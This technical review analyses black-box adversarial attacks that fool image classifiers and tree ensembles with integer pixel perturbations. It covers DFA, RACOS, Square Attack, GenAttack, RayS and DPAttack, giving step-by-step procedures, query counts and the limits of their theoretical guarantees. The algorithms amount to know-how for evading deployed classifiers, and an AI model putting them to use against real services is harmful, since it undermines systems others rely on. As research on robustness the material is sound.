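*Fast Falsification of Neural Networks using Property Directed Testing* (Das, Mohalik and colleagues, 2021) describes another RACOS-based search, which keeps each narrowed range for the following rounds instead of restoring it. The search stops without a result once all the ranges are narrower than a set threshold. Das and colleagues used it to look for inputs that violate safety requirements in 45 networks for the aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu, and it found every violation that the verification tools in their comparison reported. But keeping the narrowed ranges can permanently exclude a solution, whereas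 DFA can always return to a value it has excluded. Das and colleagues state that a search without a result doesn't prove a network safe.

### Queries and settings

DFA stores the scores of old perturbations, so only new ones cost queries. Bu and colleagues used s = 3 and k = 2 in all their experiments, which means five queries at the start and three per iteration. After n iterations, the attack has used

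5 + 3n

queries. In their worked example, they attacked a photograph of a flamingo with a budget of 20 levels, and after 388 iterations Inception-v3 classified it as a hook. That comes to 5 + 3 × 388 = 1,169 queries. They capped each run at 30,000 iterations, or 90,005 queries, and also set a time limit.

| Setting | MNIST digits | ImageNet photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | 64 levels | 10 levels |
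| Coordinates changed per new sample (u) | 2 | 10 |
| Grid searched | the full image | 100 × 100 × 3 |
| Target class in targeted attacks | 4th most probable | 11th most probable |
| Time limit per image | 3 minutes | 30 minutes |

The targeted attacks are probably easier than they would be with a random target, because the target is the class that the network already ranks eleventh most probable out of ImageNet's 1,000.

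DFA's pool of five gives it at most three bad values to compare at each coordinate, whereas RACOS with Yu and colleagues' settings has 99 bad samples to exclude. In exchange, DFA can act on new information after every three queries.

### Searching a smaller grid

Changing ten of a photograph's 268,203 values would hardly affect the classifier's probabilities. More generally, in their paper on *ZOOpt*, a software toolbox that includes RACOS, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2018) warn that derivative-free optimisation performs much worse as the number of variables grows. In *Towards Consistent and Efficient Decision based Attacks*, Duwe (2026) considers a smaller search space necessary for most adversarial attacks because full-size images have too many values.

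For photographs, DFA therefore searches for a perturbation of 100 by 100 pixels in three channels and enlarges it to 299 by 299 before adding it to the image. This reduces the number of variables from 268,203 to 30,000. Bu and colleagues suggest bilinear resizing, which fills in the pixels between grid points with weighted averages of the nearest grid values. Changing one grid value then affects a patch of roughly six by six pixels in that channel, most strongly in the middle. Changing ten grid values can alter about 360 pixel values, which makes a change in the score more likely.

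The averages are usually fractions, even though the search itself uses only integers. If two neighbouring grid points have the values 3 and −4, the perturbation is 0.67 a third of the way between them and −1.67 at two thirds, and the attacker has to round these to 1 and −2. To avoid a rounding gap, the attacker has to round before each query, not only at the end, so that each score belongs to the exact image that the attacker would save. Bu and colleagues report a gap of zero for DFA and count its queries on integer images, which is consistent with rounding before each query.

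The enlarged perturbation stays within the budget because an average of values between −10 and 10 also lies between −10 and 10, and so does the nearest integer. Some resizing methods, such as bicubic, can overshoot the values they interpolate and would need another clipping step.

The smaller grid rules out many perturbations. For instance, it cannot represent patterns that alternate from one pixel to the next, because enlarging it produces only smooth transitions between grid points. So if DFA fails on the small grid, an integer adversarial example may still exist within the same budget.

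Most of a successful perturbation may be left over from the first random draw. If the flamingo run used the standard grid of 30,000 points and changed ten grid values per new sample, each iteration could change at most ten more points of the initial perturbation. After 388 iterations, the final perturbation would differ from its ancestor among the first five at no more than 3,880 points, so at least 87% of it would still be the original random noise.

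The size of DFA's perturbations supports the same conclusion. Random integers between −10 and 10 have a root-mean-square size of 6.06 levels. Across all the coordinates of an Inception-v3 input, that gives an L2 distance of 12.3 on the 0-to-1 scale. Bilinear enlargement averages neighbouring values, which reduces the distance by about a third, to 8.2. Bu and colleagues report an average L2 distance of 8.33 for DFA's untargeted attacks at that budget, so the average perturbation is about as large as enlarged random noise. Since DFA nearly always succeeded in those tests, a modest number of well-chosen changes to the noise seems to have usually been enough.

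### When the samples become near-copies

At the start, the good perturbation in DFA's range rule nearly always differs from at least one of the three bad ones at a given coordinate, because all five perturbations are independent. At a budget of 10, the chance that all three bad ones match the good one there is (1/21)³, or about 1 in 9,000. But every later perturbation is a copy of a good one with at most ten grid values changed. Copies tend to score about as well as their originals, so they soon replace the bad perturbations from the first draw. After some iterations, all five will probably derive from the same earlier perturbation and be identical almost everywhere.

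The rule then has no values to choose from. Even if each of the three bad perturbations differed from the good one at 200 of the 30,000 grid points, a randomly picked coordinate would have the same value in all four at least 98% of the time. At such a coordinate, no bad value lies above or below the good one. Since zero is not greater than zero, the pseudocode moves to the second branch of step 5, which is undefined because it takes the largest member of an empty set. Both the preprint and the journal version have this gap, and a working program has to fill it in some way.

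RACOS's rule for two-valued variables handles equal values. A coordinate where all samples have the same value excludes none of the bad ones, so the loop picks another coordinate. In the pseudocode of Das and colleagues, if the good value isn't greater than the bad one, the search draws a new upper limit between the two. If they are equal, that limit is the good value. In an image attack, a coordinate with equal values could then only stay the same or get darker. Under the mirror-image rule, which would fit DFA's second branch, it could only stay the same or get brighter.

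A more neutral solution would be to leave the range at its full width. DFA would then spend most of its time copying a good perturbation, replacing ten values at random and keeping the result if it scored well enough. This is an ordinary search by mutation and selection, which can work even with random changes because selection keeps the better copies. But the range rule, which Bu and colleagues present as the main difference between DFA and earlier heuristic attacks, would then contribute little after the opening phase.

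The range rule is also weak at the start, even though it is well defined then. Each early perturbation's score depends on tens of thousands of random values at once, so whether the bad perturbations lie above or below the good one at a single coordinate is mostly chance. The experiments in the journal version compare DFA with other attacks, but not with a version of DFA that lacks the range rule. They are evidence that the whole procedure finds integer adversarial examples, but they don't isolate the effect of narrowing the ranges. Running the same attack with full-width ranges throughout would be a simple way to measure that effect.

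### What the score depends on

Near-copies cause a second difficulty if the classifier is a step function. A new perturbation differs from its parent at ten grid points on photographs and at two pixels on digits. In a tree ensemble, such a change may cross none of the thresholds, so the parent and the copy get equal scores. The pseudocode has no rule for breaking ties. If the program keeps the older perturbation, the search makes no progress until a single change crosses a threshold, whereas keeping the newer one lets the search move through the region of equal scores and perhaps reach a threshold. Larger values of u would also help, at the risk of undoing earlier progress.

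The same thing can happen with a neural network if the service rounds its probabilities. When the classifier is very confident and the service reports two decimals, the runner-up's probability may round to 0.00 for every sample, and all the samples then score 1. In a targeted attack, the target's probability is even more likely to round to zero, because it usually starts lower than the runner-up's.

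Answers that vary at random cause a different problem. DFA scores each perturbation only once, so one that got a lucky score can remain in the pool and serve as a parent for many iterations. Liu and colleagues describe the most direct remedy for noisy functions, evaluating each sample several times and averaging the results. With five evaluations per sample, the flamingo attack would have needed 5,845 queries for the same 388 iterations.

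Some services return only the top class and its probability. For this case, Bu and colleagues modify the score to be 0 if the attack succeeds and the top class's probability otherwise. An untargeted attack can use this score, since lowering that probability moves the image towards a change of class. They add that the targeted score could be adapted similarly, but it is hard to see how, because the service returns the target's probability only when the target is already the top class. Until then, the attacker can't tell whether a perturbation has brought the image closer to the target.

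Even the modified score fails when the classifier returns only a label, a case Bu and colleagues also leave to future work. Duwe addresses it with CMA-ES, another derivative-free optimiser that works with a population of samples. Each sample requires one query, and the attack's new query strategy lets CMA-ES run 80% more iterations with the same number of queries.

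## Other gradient-free ways to search for a perturbation

DFA tries only whole-number changes, while most other black-box attacks treat pixel values as real numbers between 0 and 1. These attacks can avoid rounding if they pick each change from a short list of values, because the list can be made up of integers. If they average values, scale them or add Gaussian noise, they produce fractions, which the attacker must round before each query.

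### Estimating a gradient from queries

Like DFA, ZOO and NES rely only on queries, but they use them to estimate the gradient and then follow it. ZOO raises and lowers a coordinate slightly and compares the resulting scores. Alzantot, Zhang and colleagues (2018) calculate in *GenAttack* that a full estimate for an Inception-v3 input takes 536,406 queries, two per coordinate. To use fewer queries, ZOO updates one coordinate at a time, works on a smaller grid and picks important coordinates more often.

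NES changes all the coordinates at once. It draws n random vectors u_i and computes

(1/σn) Σ [f(x + σu_i) − f(x − σu_i)] u_i,

where f is the loss and σ sets the size of each probe. Vectors along which the loss rises get a positive weight, and those along which it falls get a negative one.

Both attacks assume that a small step changes the score. In *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization*, Moon, An and Song (2019) tried σ values of 0.0001, 0.001 and 0.01 when tuning NES. On the 0-to-1 scale, 0.001 is about a quarter of an integer level. If the target accepts only integer images and the probes are Gaussian, rounding to the nearest integer cancels about 95% of the changes in a probe with that σ. At 0.0001 it cancels practically all of them, so both queries contain the same image and the estimated gradient is zero. Against a decision tree, even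 an unrounded probe leaves the score unchanged unless it crosses a threshold.

Probing in whole levels would avoid the rounding problem, but the gradient step that follows would still produce fractions. The attacker can also set that step to one level, but this was one of the changes that made NES-PGD much less efficient in Bu and colleagues' audit.

### Why corners matter

Several attacks consider only corners, perturbations in which every coordinate changes by plus or minus the full budget. Moon and colleagues justify this with a linear approximation. For a small perturbation δ, the loss changes by roughly

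g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … ,

where g_i is the gradient at coordinate i. Each term depends on one coordinate only, so the best choice for each δ_i is +ε or −ε, depending on the sign of g_i. Moon and colleagues also ran a white-box gradient attack to convergence on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, with a budget of 8 levels. Most of the resulting changes were at the limits of the budget, and tests on ImageNet gave similar results.

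Restricting the search to corners makes it far smaller. A 100 × 100 × 3 grid with a budget of 10 levels has 21^30,000 integer perturbations, or about 10^39,667, but only 2^30,000 corners, or about 10^9,031. The attacker still can't try them all, but only has to choose a sign for each coordinate instead of one of 21 values.

If the budget is a whole number of levels, every corner gives a valid integer image, even after clipping. The common ImageNet budget of 0.05 is 12.75 levels, so a pixel stored as 120 becomes 132.75 or 107.25. Rounding to the nearest integer gives 133 or 107, a change of 13 levels, which exceeds the budget. An attacker can avoid this by rounding the budget down to 12 levels, which gives up 6% of the permitted change. With a budget of 0.01, or 2.55 levels, rounding down to 2 levels gives up 22%.

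One drawback of corner perturbations is that they are as large as the budget allows. At 10 levels, a corner perturbation of an Inception-v3 input has an L2 distance of about 20 on the 0-to-1 scale, compared with an average of 8.3 for DFA's untargeted attacks. A corner search can also miss an adversarial example inside the box. Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2024) write in *ADBA* that earlier work proved the optimal solution is at a corner, but the argument above proves this only for the linear approximation. For example, a tree might give the wrong class only when a certain pixel is between 122 and 125. If the stored value is 120 and the budget is 10, the corner values 110 and 130 are both outside this range, but DFA can reach it with any change from +2 to +5.

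### Choosing signs block by block

Moon and colleagues' attack, Parsimonious, searches the corners with a greedy algorithm. It keeps a set S of locations that change by +ε, while all other locations change by −ε. On ImageNet, it runs as follows:

1. Divide a 256 × 256 perturbation into blocks of 32 × 32 pixels in each of the three channels, which gives 192 blocks. Start with all of them at −ε, so that the whole image is darker.
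2. Test what happens to the loss when a block switches to +ε. Switch the block with the largest gain, and continue as long as some block still gives a gain.
3. Test the blocks at +ε in the same way, and switch back those whose removal raises the loss.
4. Split each block into four and repeat from step 2, keeping the signs found so far.

Here a higher loss is better for the attacker, and the attack ends as soon as the classifier makes the intended mistake. Moon and colleagues process the blocks in batches of 64 to avoid testing every block before making any change. Most attacks end while the blocks are still large. With 192 blocks there are only about 6 × 10^57 patterns.

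A plain greedy search retests every remaining block after each switch. Parsimonious saves queries by keeping the blocks in a list, ordered by their last measured gain, and retesting only the top one. If that block's new gain is still larger than the next block's recorded gain, the attack switches it. Otherwise, the attack returns the block to the list with its new gain.

The shortcut finds the best block only if gains never grow as the attack switches more blocks, a property called submodularity. Moon and colleagues show that the attack's loss lacks this property with a two-pixel example, in which switching the second pixel raises the loss by 0.57 if the first is still at −ε, but by 1.43 if the first has already switched. Parsimonious can therefore miss a block that has become more valuable since its last test. On 100 CIFAR-10 images, greedy insertion still reached losses comparable to a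 white-box gradient attack's, and insertion followed by removal did slightly better.

Moon and colleagues enlarge the 256 × 256 perturbation to fit a 299 × 299 image using nearest-neighbour resizing, which copies values instead of averaging them, so every pixel still changes by exactly plus or minus ε. Parsimonious is therefore an integer attack throughout when the budget ε is a whole number of levels. Their CIFAR-10 budget is 8 levels, but their ImageNet budgets of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.05 are not whole numbers of levels.

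### Random squares

*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) starts with vertical stripes one pixel wide, each with a random sign in each colour channel. At every iteration, it places a square at a random position instead of ranking blocks or keeping a fixed grid. It picks +2ε or −2ε at random for each channel, adds that value to the current perturbation inside the square, and clips the result to the budget and the legal pixel range. A pixel at −ε that receives +2ε moves to +ε, and one already at +ε stays there, so the whole square ends up with one sign per channel.

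The attack submits the new image and keeps it if the loss falls. The loss is the correct class's score minus the highest score of any other class, so, unlike DFA's untargeted score, it takes the correct class into account.

The squares shrink on a fixed schedule. In a run of 10,000 iterations, the share of the image that a square covers halves at iterations 10, 50, 200, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000. Squares that start at 5% of a 299 × 299 image shrink from 67 pixels on a side to 4. The starting share is the only setting to tune.

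This version of Square Attack produces integers whenever the budget is a whole number of levels. The L2 version doesn't, because it adds smoothly graded patches and rescales them to a fixed total length.

Square Attack needs no gradient, but it could work poorly against step functions because it keeps a new image only if the loss is strictly lower, and so rejects ties. Its large early squares probably cross many of a tree ensemble's thresholds, but the smaller, later ones may cross none. Squares suit images because neighbouring pixels are related and convolutional networks process them together. The order of columns in a data table is usually arbitrary, so adjacent columns need not be related.

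### Genetic algorithms, differential evolution and particle swarms

GenAttack evolves a small population of perturbed images towards a target class. In each generation, it does the following:

1. Score each of the six images by the log-probability of the target class minus the log of the other classes' combined probability.
2. Carry the best image over unchanged.
3. Draw pairs of parents, with better images more likely to be chosen.
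4. Build each child by copying every value from one parent or the other.
5. Add random noise to some of the child's values and clip the result to the budget.

On ImageNet, GenAttack initially gives each value of a child a 50% chance of mutating. This chance falls by a tenth whenever the best score has not improved for 100 generations, down to a minimum of 10%. The range of the noise shrinks in a similar way. Even at the minimum, GenAttack changes about a tenth of a child's values, whereas DFA changes ten values in total. GenAttack's population is therefore less likely to turn into near-copies of one image.

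As printed, GenAttack's rule for mixing parents has a flaw. It takes a value from the first parent with probability

fitness₁ / (fitness₁ + fitness₂),

but the fitness is negative until the target's probability exceeds one half. If the parents have a fitness of −1 and −3, the better one contributes only a quarter of the values. A working program needs positive weights, such as the probabilities that GenAttack already computes for choosing parents.

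GenAttack's noise is real-valued, so the method doesn't guarantee integer changes, but it would be easy to adapt. The attacker would draw the initial changes and the mutations from integers, and copying values from parents would keep them integers. On large images, GenAttack searches a smaller grid and enlarges the result with bilinear resizing, so the attacker would also need to round after that step.

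Differential evolution is another population method. Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017), in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, use it to change a single pixel by any amount. Each candidate consists of five numbers, two for the pixel's position and three for its colour. The attack starts with 400 candidates and makes 400 children in each round by the rule

child = a + 0.5 × (b − c),

where a, b and c are randomly chosen members of the population. (Su and colleagues print a plus sign instead of the minus, apparently by mistake.) Each child competes only with the parent that has the same number in the list, which helps keep the population varied. With a limit of 100 rounds, a run takes at most 40,400 queries.

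The factor of 0.5 turns odd differences into half-integers, and the initial colours come from a Gaussian distribution that puts nearly a third of them outside 0 to 255. The attacker therefore has to round and clip both position and colour, which should do little harm because the changes can be very large. The integer search space is also far smaller than DFA's, with about 17 billion possible one-pixel changes to a 32 × 32 image. Su and colleagues say that their method can attack non-differentiable networks, but they tested only networks with ordinary gradients, so their claim, like the same claim about DFA, rests on the method's design rather than on tests.

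In a particle swarm, each candidate has a velocity. At every step, the algorithm changes that velocity to pull the candidate towards the best point the candidate has visited and the best point any member of the swarm has found, with a random weight on each pull. These weights make the new positions fractional, so a swarm attack on stored images would have to round each position before querying the classifier.

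### Evolution strategies on tiles

Meunier, Atif and Teytaud (2019), in *Yet another but more efficient black-box adversarial attack*, divide the image into square tiles and give all the pixels in a tile the same change. They choose the changes with evolution strategies, optimisers that draw random candidates from a distribution and adjust it according to the candidates' scores.

The (1+1) strategy, the simplest one tested, keeps a single current point and adds random noise to it. If the new point is at least as good, it replaces the old one and the step size doubles. If it is worse, the step size shrinks by a factor of 2^(1/4), about 1.19, so four failures undo the doubling from one success. Because ties count as successes, the strategy keeps moving on a flat stretch of a step function and takes ever larger steps. This makes it more likely to cross a threshold than Square Attack, which rejects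 ties.

CMA-ES draws several candidates at a time from a Gaussian distribution. It moves the distribution's centre towards the better ones and learns which combinations of coordinates tend to help. Storing the relationships between coordinates takes a lot of memory when there are many of them, so a simpler version, Diagonal CMA, learns only a separate step size for each coordinate.

Meunier and colleagues combined these optimisers with two kinds of search space. In the continuous version, the optimiser picks any real number τ for each tile, and the change is

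ε · tanh(τ),

which always lies between −ε and +ε. These changes are fractions, but many end up close to the corners. With a budget of 10 levels, any τ above 1.83 gives a change that rounds to +10. In the discretised version, the optimiser chooses two numbers, a and b, for each tile, and the change is +ε with probability

e^a / (e^a + e^b)

and −ε otherwise. Every query then submits a corner, which is an integer image if the budget is a whole number of levels. Meunier and colleagues used 0.05 on ImageNet, so their corners weren't integers.

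In targeted attacks with Diagonal CMA, the continuous version succeeded on 94% of images and the discretised one on 64%. Meunier and colleagues attribute the lower success of discretised search in untargeted attacks to its restriction to corners, but that restriction can't fully explain the gap here, because Parsimonious also uses only corners and reached 100% in the same test. One difference is that Parsimonious can split its blocks when a coarse pattern fails, while the discretised search keeps its tiles the same size. Its random sampling may also matter, because the same a and b can produce different images with different scores.

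Meunier and colleagues also found that a single random tiled pattern often fools a network without any search. They attribute much of their attacks' speed to this, since the first few queries are close to random guesses. This finding fits the earlier estimate that a successful DFA perturbation may consist mostly of its initial random noise.

### Fitting a model to the scores

Some optimisers use past queries to build a model of the score and search the model before spending another query. BOBYQA fits a quadratic function,

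m(x) = a + cᵀx + ½ xᵀMx,

that agrees with the scores at the sampled points. Many quadratic functions usually do, so BOBYQA takes the one whose matrix M differs least from the previous one. It then finds a low point of the model, queries the classifier there and updates the fit.

For a grid of 30,000 values, M has 900 million entries. *An Empirical Study of Derivative-Free-Optimization Algorithms for Targeted Black-Box Attacks* (2020) therefore describes such methods as impractical on full images and reduces the number of variables by working on a subset of pixels at a time or searching coarse grids before finer ones. Even a linear model of 50 variables needs 51 samples. *A Model-Based Derivative-Free Approach to Black-Box Adversarial Examples* (2020) limits the queries in each run of BOBYQA, because a few steps are enough to find the minimum once the model is built.

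The minimum of a quadratic model is generally not an integer. An attacker can round it before the query and fit the model to the rounded point, so that each score is matched to the input that produced it. But a quadratic fits a step function poorly. If all the samples lie on the same step, their scores are equal and the model has no slope to fit.

Bayesian optimisation uses a probabilistic model, usually a Gaussian process, to estimate the score at each untried point and the uncertainty of that estimate. The attacker next queries a point with a good expected score or high uncertainty. This suits problems where each query takes a lot of time or money, but the method struggles as the number of variables grows. Meunier and colleagues left it out because its initial sampling stage was too demanding for their problem, and Andriushchenko and colleagues judge it competitive only when the attacker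 has very few queries.

*GRAPE* (Suwandi and Yin, 2026) addresses the problem by searching near the current point. It uses the Gaussian process to infer a probable gradient from the scores, uses some queries to make that estimate more precise, and then chooses a direction by how far the score should fall if it falls at all. In the paper's example, two directions both have a 97.7% chance of lowering the score, but their expected slopes are 2.05 and 0.21. An earlier method that considered only the chance of improvement would rate them equally. Suwandi and Yin report an average speed-up of 5.4 times over other methods in adversarial attacks. GRAPE assumes a continuous function and moves along real-valued directions, so it is closer to NES than to an integer search, and its design does not help with the steps in a tree's output.

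### Searching along rays with labels alone

With label-only feedback, none of the scores above are available. Cheng, Le and colleagues (2018), in *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack*, get around this by measuring distances. For a direction θ from the original image x with class y, they define

g(θ) = the smallest λ > 0 for which f(x + λθ/‖θ‖) ≠ y.

The attacker moves outwards in equal steps until the label changes, then repeatedly halves the last interval to locate the boundary. Searches after the first take fewer queries because the boundary is usually close to its previous distance. The attacker then slightly alters the direction θ in 20 random ways and estimates the gradient of the distance g from the resulting changes. The attacker uses this estimate to find directions in which the boundary is closer.

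This works even for some step functions. Take the earlier example of a tree that changes its answer when the second pixel falls from 200 to 150. Along a ray that lowers the pixel by 0.80 levels per unit of distance, the boundary is 50/0.80 = 62.5 levels away. If the ray turns so that the pixel falls by 0.81 levels per unit, the distance drops to 61.7 levels. The distance changes smoothly even though the label jumps, so Cheng and colleagues applied the attack to boosted decision trees as well as neural networks. They describe g as usually continuous, but it can jump when a slight turn makes the ray miss one wrong region and hit another further away.

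The search is real-valued and ends at the decision boundary, where rounding is most likely to undo an attack. Rounding before every query would keep the images integer-valued but make small changes in distance harder to measure.

*RayS* (Chen, 2020) combines distance measurements with corners. Each direction is a list of +1s and −1s, one for each coordinate, and RayS looks for the direction in which the boundary is nearest. It starts with +1 everywhere, which brightens the whole image evenly. It then splits the list into two halves, flips the signs in each half in turn, and keeps a flip if the boundary is closer in the new direction. The next rounds use quarters, eighths and so on. RayS needs no gradient estimate, but it measures each distance by binary search.

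RayS changes every coordinate by the same amount r, a real number, which makes rounding unusually simple. If an image becomes adversarial at r = 9.4 levels, rounding to the nearest integer gives a change of 9 at every coordinate, just short of the boundary. The attacker can round up to 10 instead, and the image will usually still be adversarial because it lies further along the same ray.

RayS could also search only whole levels from the start. Finding a distance between 0 and 255 to the nearest level takes about 8 queries, compared with 10 for the precision of 0.001 on the 0-to-1 scale that Wang and colleagues cite for RayS. But the coarser search would miss small improvements. If a flip moved the boundary from 9.4 to 9.1 levels, the first whole level past it would still be 10, so the search would discard the flip, even though several such gains could add up to a full level.

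### Newer work on discrete search

Recent work still searches the corners but tries to use fewer queries to choose among them. ADBA, an attack by Wang and colleagues, avoids measuring each boundary exactly. It flips two neighbouring blocks separately to get two new directions, and compares them only if at least one fools the classifier at the current best distance. To compare them, it tests both at the same distance. If only one fools the classifier, that direction is better and the comparison ends. If both do, ADBA tries a shorter distance, and if neither does, a longer one. Wang and colleagues found that the median of typical boundary distances is a good distance to test, and that a comparison then takes four queries on average. The distance is still a real number, but an attacker could restrict it to whole levels, as with RayS.

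*GreedyPixel* (2025) applies the greedy approach to individual pixels. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead changes the starting pattern and the shape of the blocks. RayS and ADBA start with the same sign everywhere, regardless of the image. Without querying the classifier, Liu and colleagues' DPAttack splits the original image into small blocks, measures how strongly each contains coarse and fine patterns, and uses these statistics to generate the initial signs.

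DPAttack then flips regions that follow the initial pattern. RayS divides the flattened image into stretches of equal length, so one stretch can contain both pixels that should go up and pixels that should go down. Flipping such a stretch helps at some pixels and hurts at others, so the effects partly cancel. Flipping coherent regions reduces this cancellation, provided the initial pattern resembles the signs of the true gradient. DPAttack therefore depends more on the target having a useful gradient, even though the attacker never computes one. A tree ensemble's gradient is zero almost everywhere, which removes the reason to expect a better start, but the attack can still run and its sign flips can still cross the trees' thresholds.

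## What mathematical analysis says about the number of queries

The baseline for any search is blind guessing. If a share s of all allowed perturbations fools the classifier, an attacker who draws them at random needs about

(1/s) · ln(1/δ)

queries to succeed with probability 1 − δ. With one success per million perturbations, a 99% chance takes 4.6 million queries. A better search needs fewer only if the classifier's answers lead it to places where successes are more common. Theorems about query numbers have to assume this in some form, and integer inputs and step-like classifiers don't always fit the assumption.

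### The bound for RACOS

Yu and colleagues count the evaluations RACOS needs to come within ε of the lowest possible score with probability 1 − δ. DFA's score is 0 for a successful perturbation and at least 0.5 otherwise, so when ε is below 0.5, coming that close means finding an adversarial example.

RACOS's box should match the good region, meaning all points that score at least as well as the round's threshold. Let λ = 0.95 be the chance that a new sample comes from the box, G the good region's share of the space, and E the share on which the box is wrong, because it includes a bad point or leaves out a good one. The bound depends on two further quantities:

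- The error-target dependence θ limits how unevenly the errors fall on the target, the set of points within ε of the minimum. If the box is wrong on 30% of the space and θ is 0.1, it is wrong on 20% to 40% of the target.
- The shrinking rate γ limits the size of the box, which may cover at most γG of the space. A smaller γ means a tighter box.

The target lies inside the good region until the search reaches it, so the box misses only those parts of the target where it is wrong. It therefore contains at least a share 1 − E − θ of the target. Dividing by the size of the box gives the advantage over blind guessing, and the number of queries is at most of the order of

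(1/s) · ln(1/δ) / [(1 − λ) + λ · A],

where A is the average of (1 − E − θ)/(γG) over all rounds. If learning the boxes takes more samples than this, that larger number applies. Suppose every box covers 1% of the space and contains 60% of the target. Then A is 60, and the 4.6 million queries fall to about 81,000.

The box has to be very accurate for this to work. Yu and colleagues measure its error on the points RACOS samples, 95% of which (λ = 0.95) come from the box itself. To bound the error on the whole space, they multiply that error by 1/(1 − λ), which is 20. An error of 5% on the sampled points therefore becomes a bound of 100%, which guarantees no advantage over blind guessing.

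### When the cost is polynomial

Yu and colleagues also prove that the number of queries grows only polynomially with the number of variables if the score f satisfies a local Lipschitz condition around its minimum x*:

L₂ · ‖x − x*‖^β₂ ≤ f(x) − f(x*) ≤ L₁ · ‖x − x*‖^β₁,

with positive constants. The score must rise as x moves away from x*, at a rate that is neither too low nor too high. For discrete problems, they prove the result only for variables with two values and measure distance by the number of variables that differ. This fits the two signs of corner search, but not DFA's 21 values per coordinate.

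Attack scores violate the left half of the condition. DFA gives every successful perturbation a score of 0, so if there are two and one is x*, the other is some distance from x* but has the same score. A score that kept falling after the first success could avoid such ties on a neural network, but usually not on a tree ensemble, because changing a pixel that the trees never test doesn't change the score.

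A problem can meet the condition and still be hard. One example is a function of n two-valued variables whose score is 0 at one point and 1 everywhere else. It meets the condition with L₁ = β₁ = β₂ = 1 and L₂ = 1/n, yet any search has to try about half of the 2ⁿ points on average. The polynomial result therefore depends on its assumptions about the learned boxes, and samples of this function provide no information for learning a useful box.

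### The sequential version and RACE-CARS

SRACOS, the sequential version of RACOS, draws one sample per round and learns from a small, biased set of earlier ones. In *Scalable Acceleration for Classification-Based Derivative-Free Optimization*, Han, Li and colleagues (2023) found two faults in the published bound for SRACOS, which has the same form as the one above. If the boxes are inaccurate enough, 1 − E − θ is zero or negative and the proof fails. The bound can also be far too pessimistic. A box that coincided with the target would be ideal, but it would count as very inaccurate because it leaves out most of the good region.

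Han and colleagues replace both quantities with simpler ones. Let η be the smallest share of the target that any box contains, and p the largest share of the space that any box covers. After r initial samples, the number of queries is at most of the order of

r + [(1/s) · ln(1/δ) − r] / [λη/p + (1 − λ)].

In the earlier example, η/p is 0.6/0.01, which again gives 60. If even one box does not overlap the target, η is 0, and at λ = 0.95 the bound is about 20 times the number of queries blind guessing needs. This version also covers integer variables, because the shares can be calculated by counting grid points.

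RACE-CARS, Han and colleagues' own algorithm, adds a step to SRACOS. With a small probability ρ per round, it shrinks the sampling region around the best point so far, multiplying the original width by a further factor c each time. Its bound replaces 1/p with

(c^−ρ + c^−(T−r)ρ) / 2,

where T is the total number of evaluations. In their test with 500 variables, c was 0.95, ρ was 0.001 and T was 50,000, which makes this factor about 7. The theorem therefore guarantees at most a sevenfold gain over blind guessing, which is very little in 500 dimensions. RACE-CARS did much better than that in the experiments, so the theorem doesn't explain its success.

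The experiments also show that shrinking the search region too fast can make results worse. One test used the 500-variable Ackley function, a standard problem with many local minima and a lowest value of 0. After 15,000 evaluations, the average result was 5.8 without shrinking and 1.7 at ρ = 0.004. At ρ = 0.02 it was 10.0, presumably because the region closed in on the wrong place.

Han and colleagues also tested RACE-CARS on a problem that combined continuous variables with up to 250 integers between −10 and 10, the same range as a ten-level budget, and it still improved on SRACOS. In another test, they introduced jumps by adding sharp-edged bumps to smooth functions, which hardly affected either algorithm. Neither test resembles a tree ensemble, though, because every step of a variable towards zero lowers the score in the integer problem, and the bumpy functions still slope between the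 edges.

### What DFA inherits

These results give DFA no useful guarantee. DFA never samples from the whole space after the first draw, so its λ is 1. The bound then becomes p/η times the number of queries that blind guessing needs, so the bound is infinite when η is 0.

For DFA, η is 0 in almost every run. Each new perturbation on a photograph differs from its parent at ten grid values, so its box contains a successful one only if one exists within ten changes of the parent. The early boxes contain none unless the first draw is already that close. The same applies to RACOS with Yu and colleagues' setting of one free coordinate, although RACOS keeps its limit of 20 times as many queries as blind guessing. DFA has no such limit and can get stuck permanently if no change of ten values improves on its pool.

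The bounds are based only on the chance that a draw hits the target directly. None of these theorems accounts for gradual improvement, such as the 388 iterations of it that the flamingo attack took.

### The cost of dimension

The number of queries needed to estimate a gradient is easier to calculate. At two queries per coordinate, a single gradient for an Inception-v3 input takes 536,406 queries, about six times DFA's cap for a whole attack.

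Random directions make each step cheaper, but the number of steps then grows with the dimension. Cheng and colleagues prove this for their label-only attack, which minimises the distance g to the decision boundary over all directions. If the gradient of g changes smoothly (in technical terms, if it is Lipschitz continuous), the attack needs at most the order of

d/δ²

iterations to bring the average squared gradient of g down to δ², where d is the number of coordinates and δ is now a precision, not a probability. If g itself is Lipschitz continuous but has kinks, the limit rises to d²/δ³. Going from a grid of 30,000 values to a full Inception-v3 input makes the first limit 9 times as large and the second 80 times.

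The result guarantees a direction that small turns can improve only slightly. The boundary in that direction may still be outside the budget, and a very different direction may be better.

Step-like classifiers fit this theorem better than they fit the RACOS theorems, but still only partly. For a tree, g varies smoothly while the ray stays on one flat face of the boundary, and it has a kink where two faces meet. Where g jumps as the ray moves from one wrong region to another, it is not Lipschitz continuous, and neither limit applies.

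Integer inputs cause another problem, because an attacker who can submit only whole levels can't measure distances nearly as precisely as the theorem requires. The error must be of order βδ², where β, the size of each trial turn, is at most of order δ/d. With δ = 0.1 and d = 268,203, and ignoring constants, the error must be around 4 billionths on the 0-to-1 scale, while one integer level is 0.004.

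### Lower bounds

The results so far are upper limits for particular methods. In *Query Complexity of Derivative-Free Optimization*, Jamieson, Nowak and Recht (2012) proved a lower limit for all methods that use noisy function values. Even on strongly convex functions, which are bowl-shaped and among the easiest to minimise, no method can guarantee that its error falls faster than 1/√T, where T is the number of evaluations. With noisy gradients, the error can fall as 1/T. Cutting the error to a tenth takes 100 times as many noisy values, but only 10 times as many noisy gradients. The limit matters for services whose answers vary at random, but it doesn't cover a classifier that always returns the same exact score for the same input.

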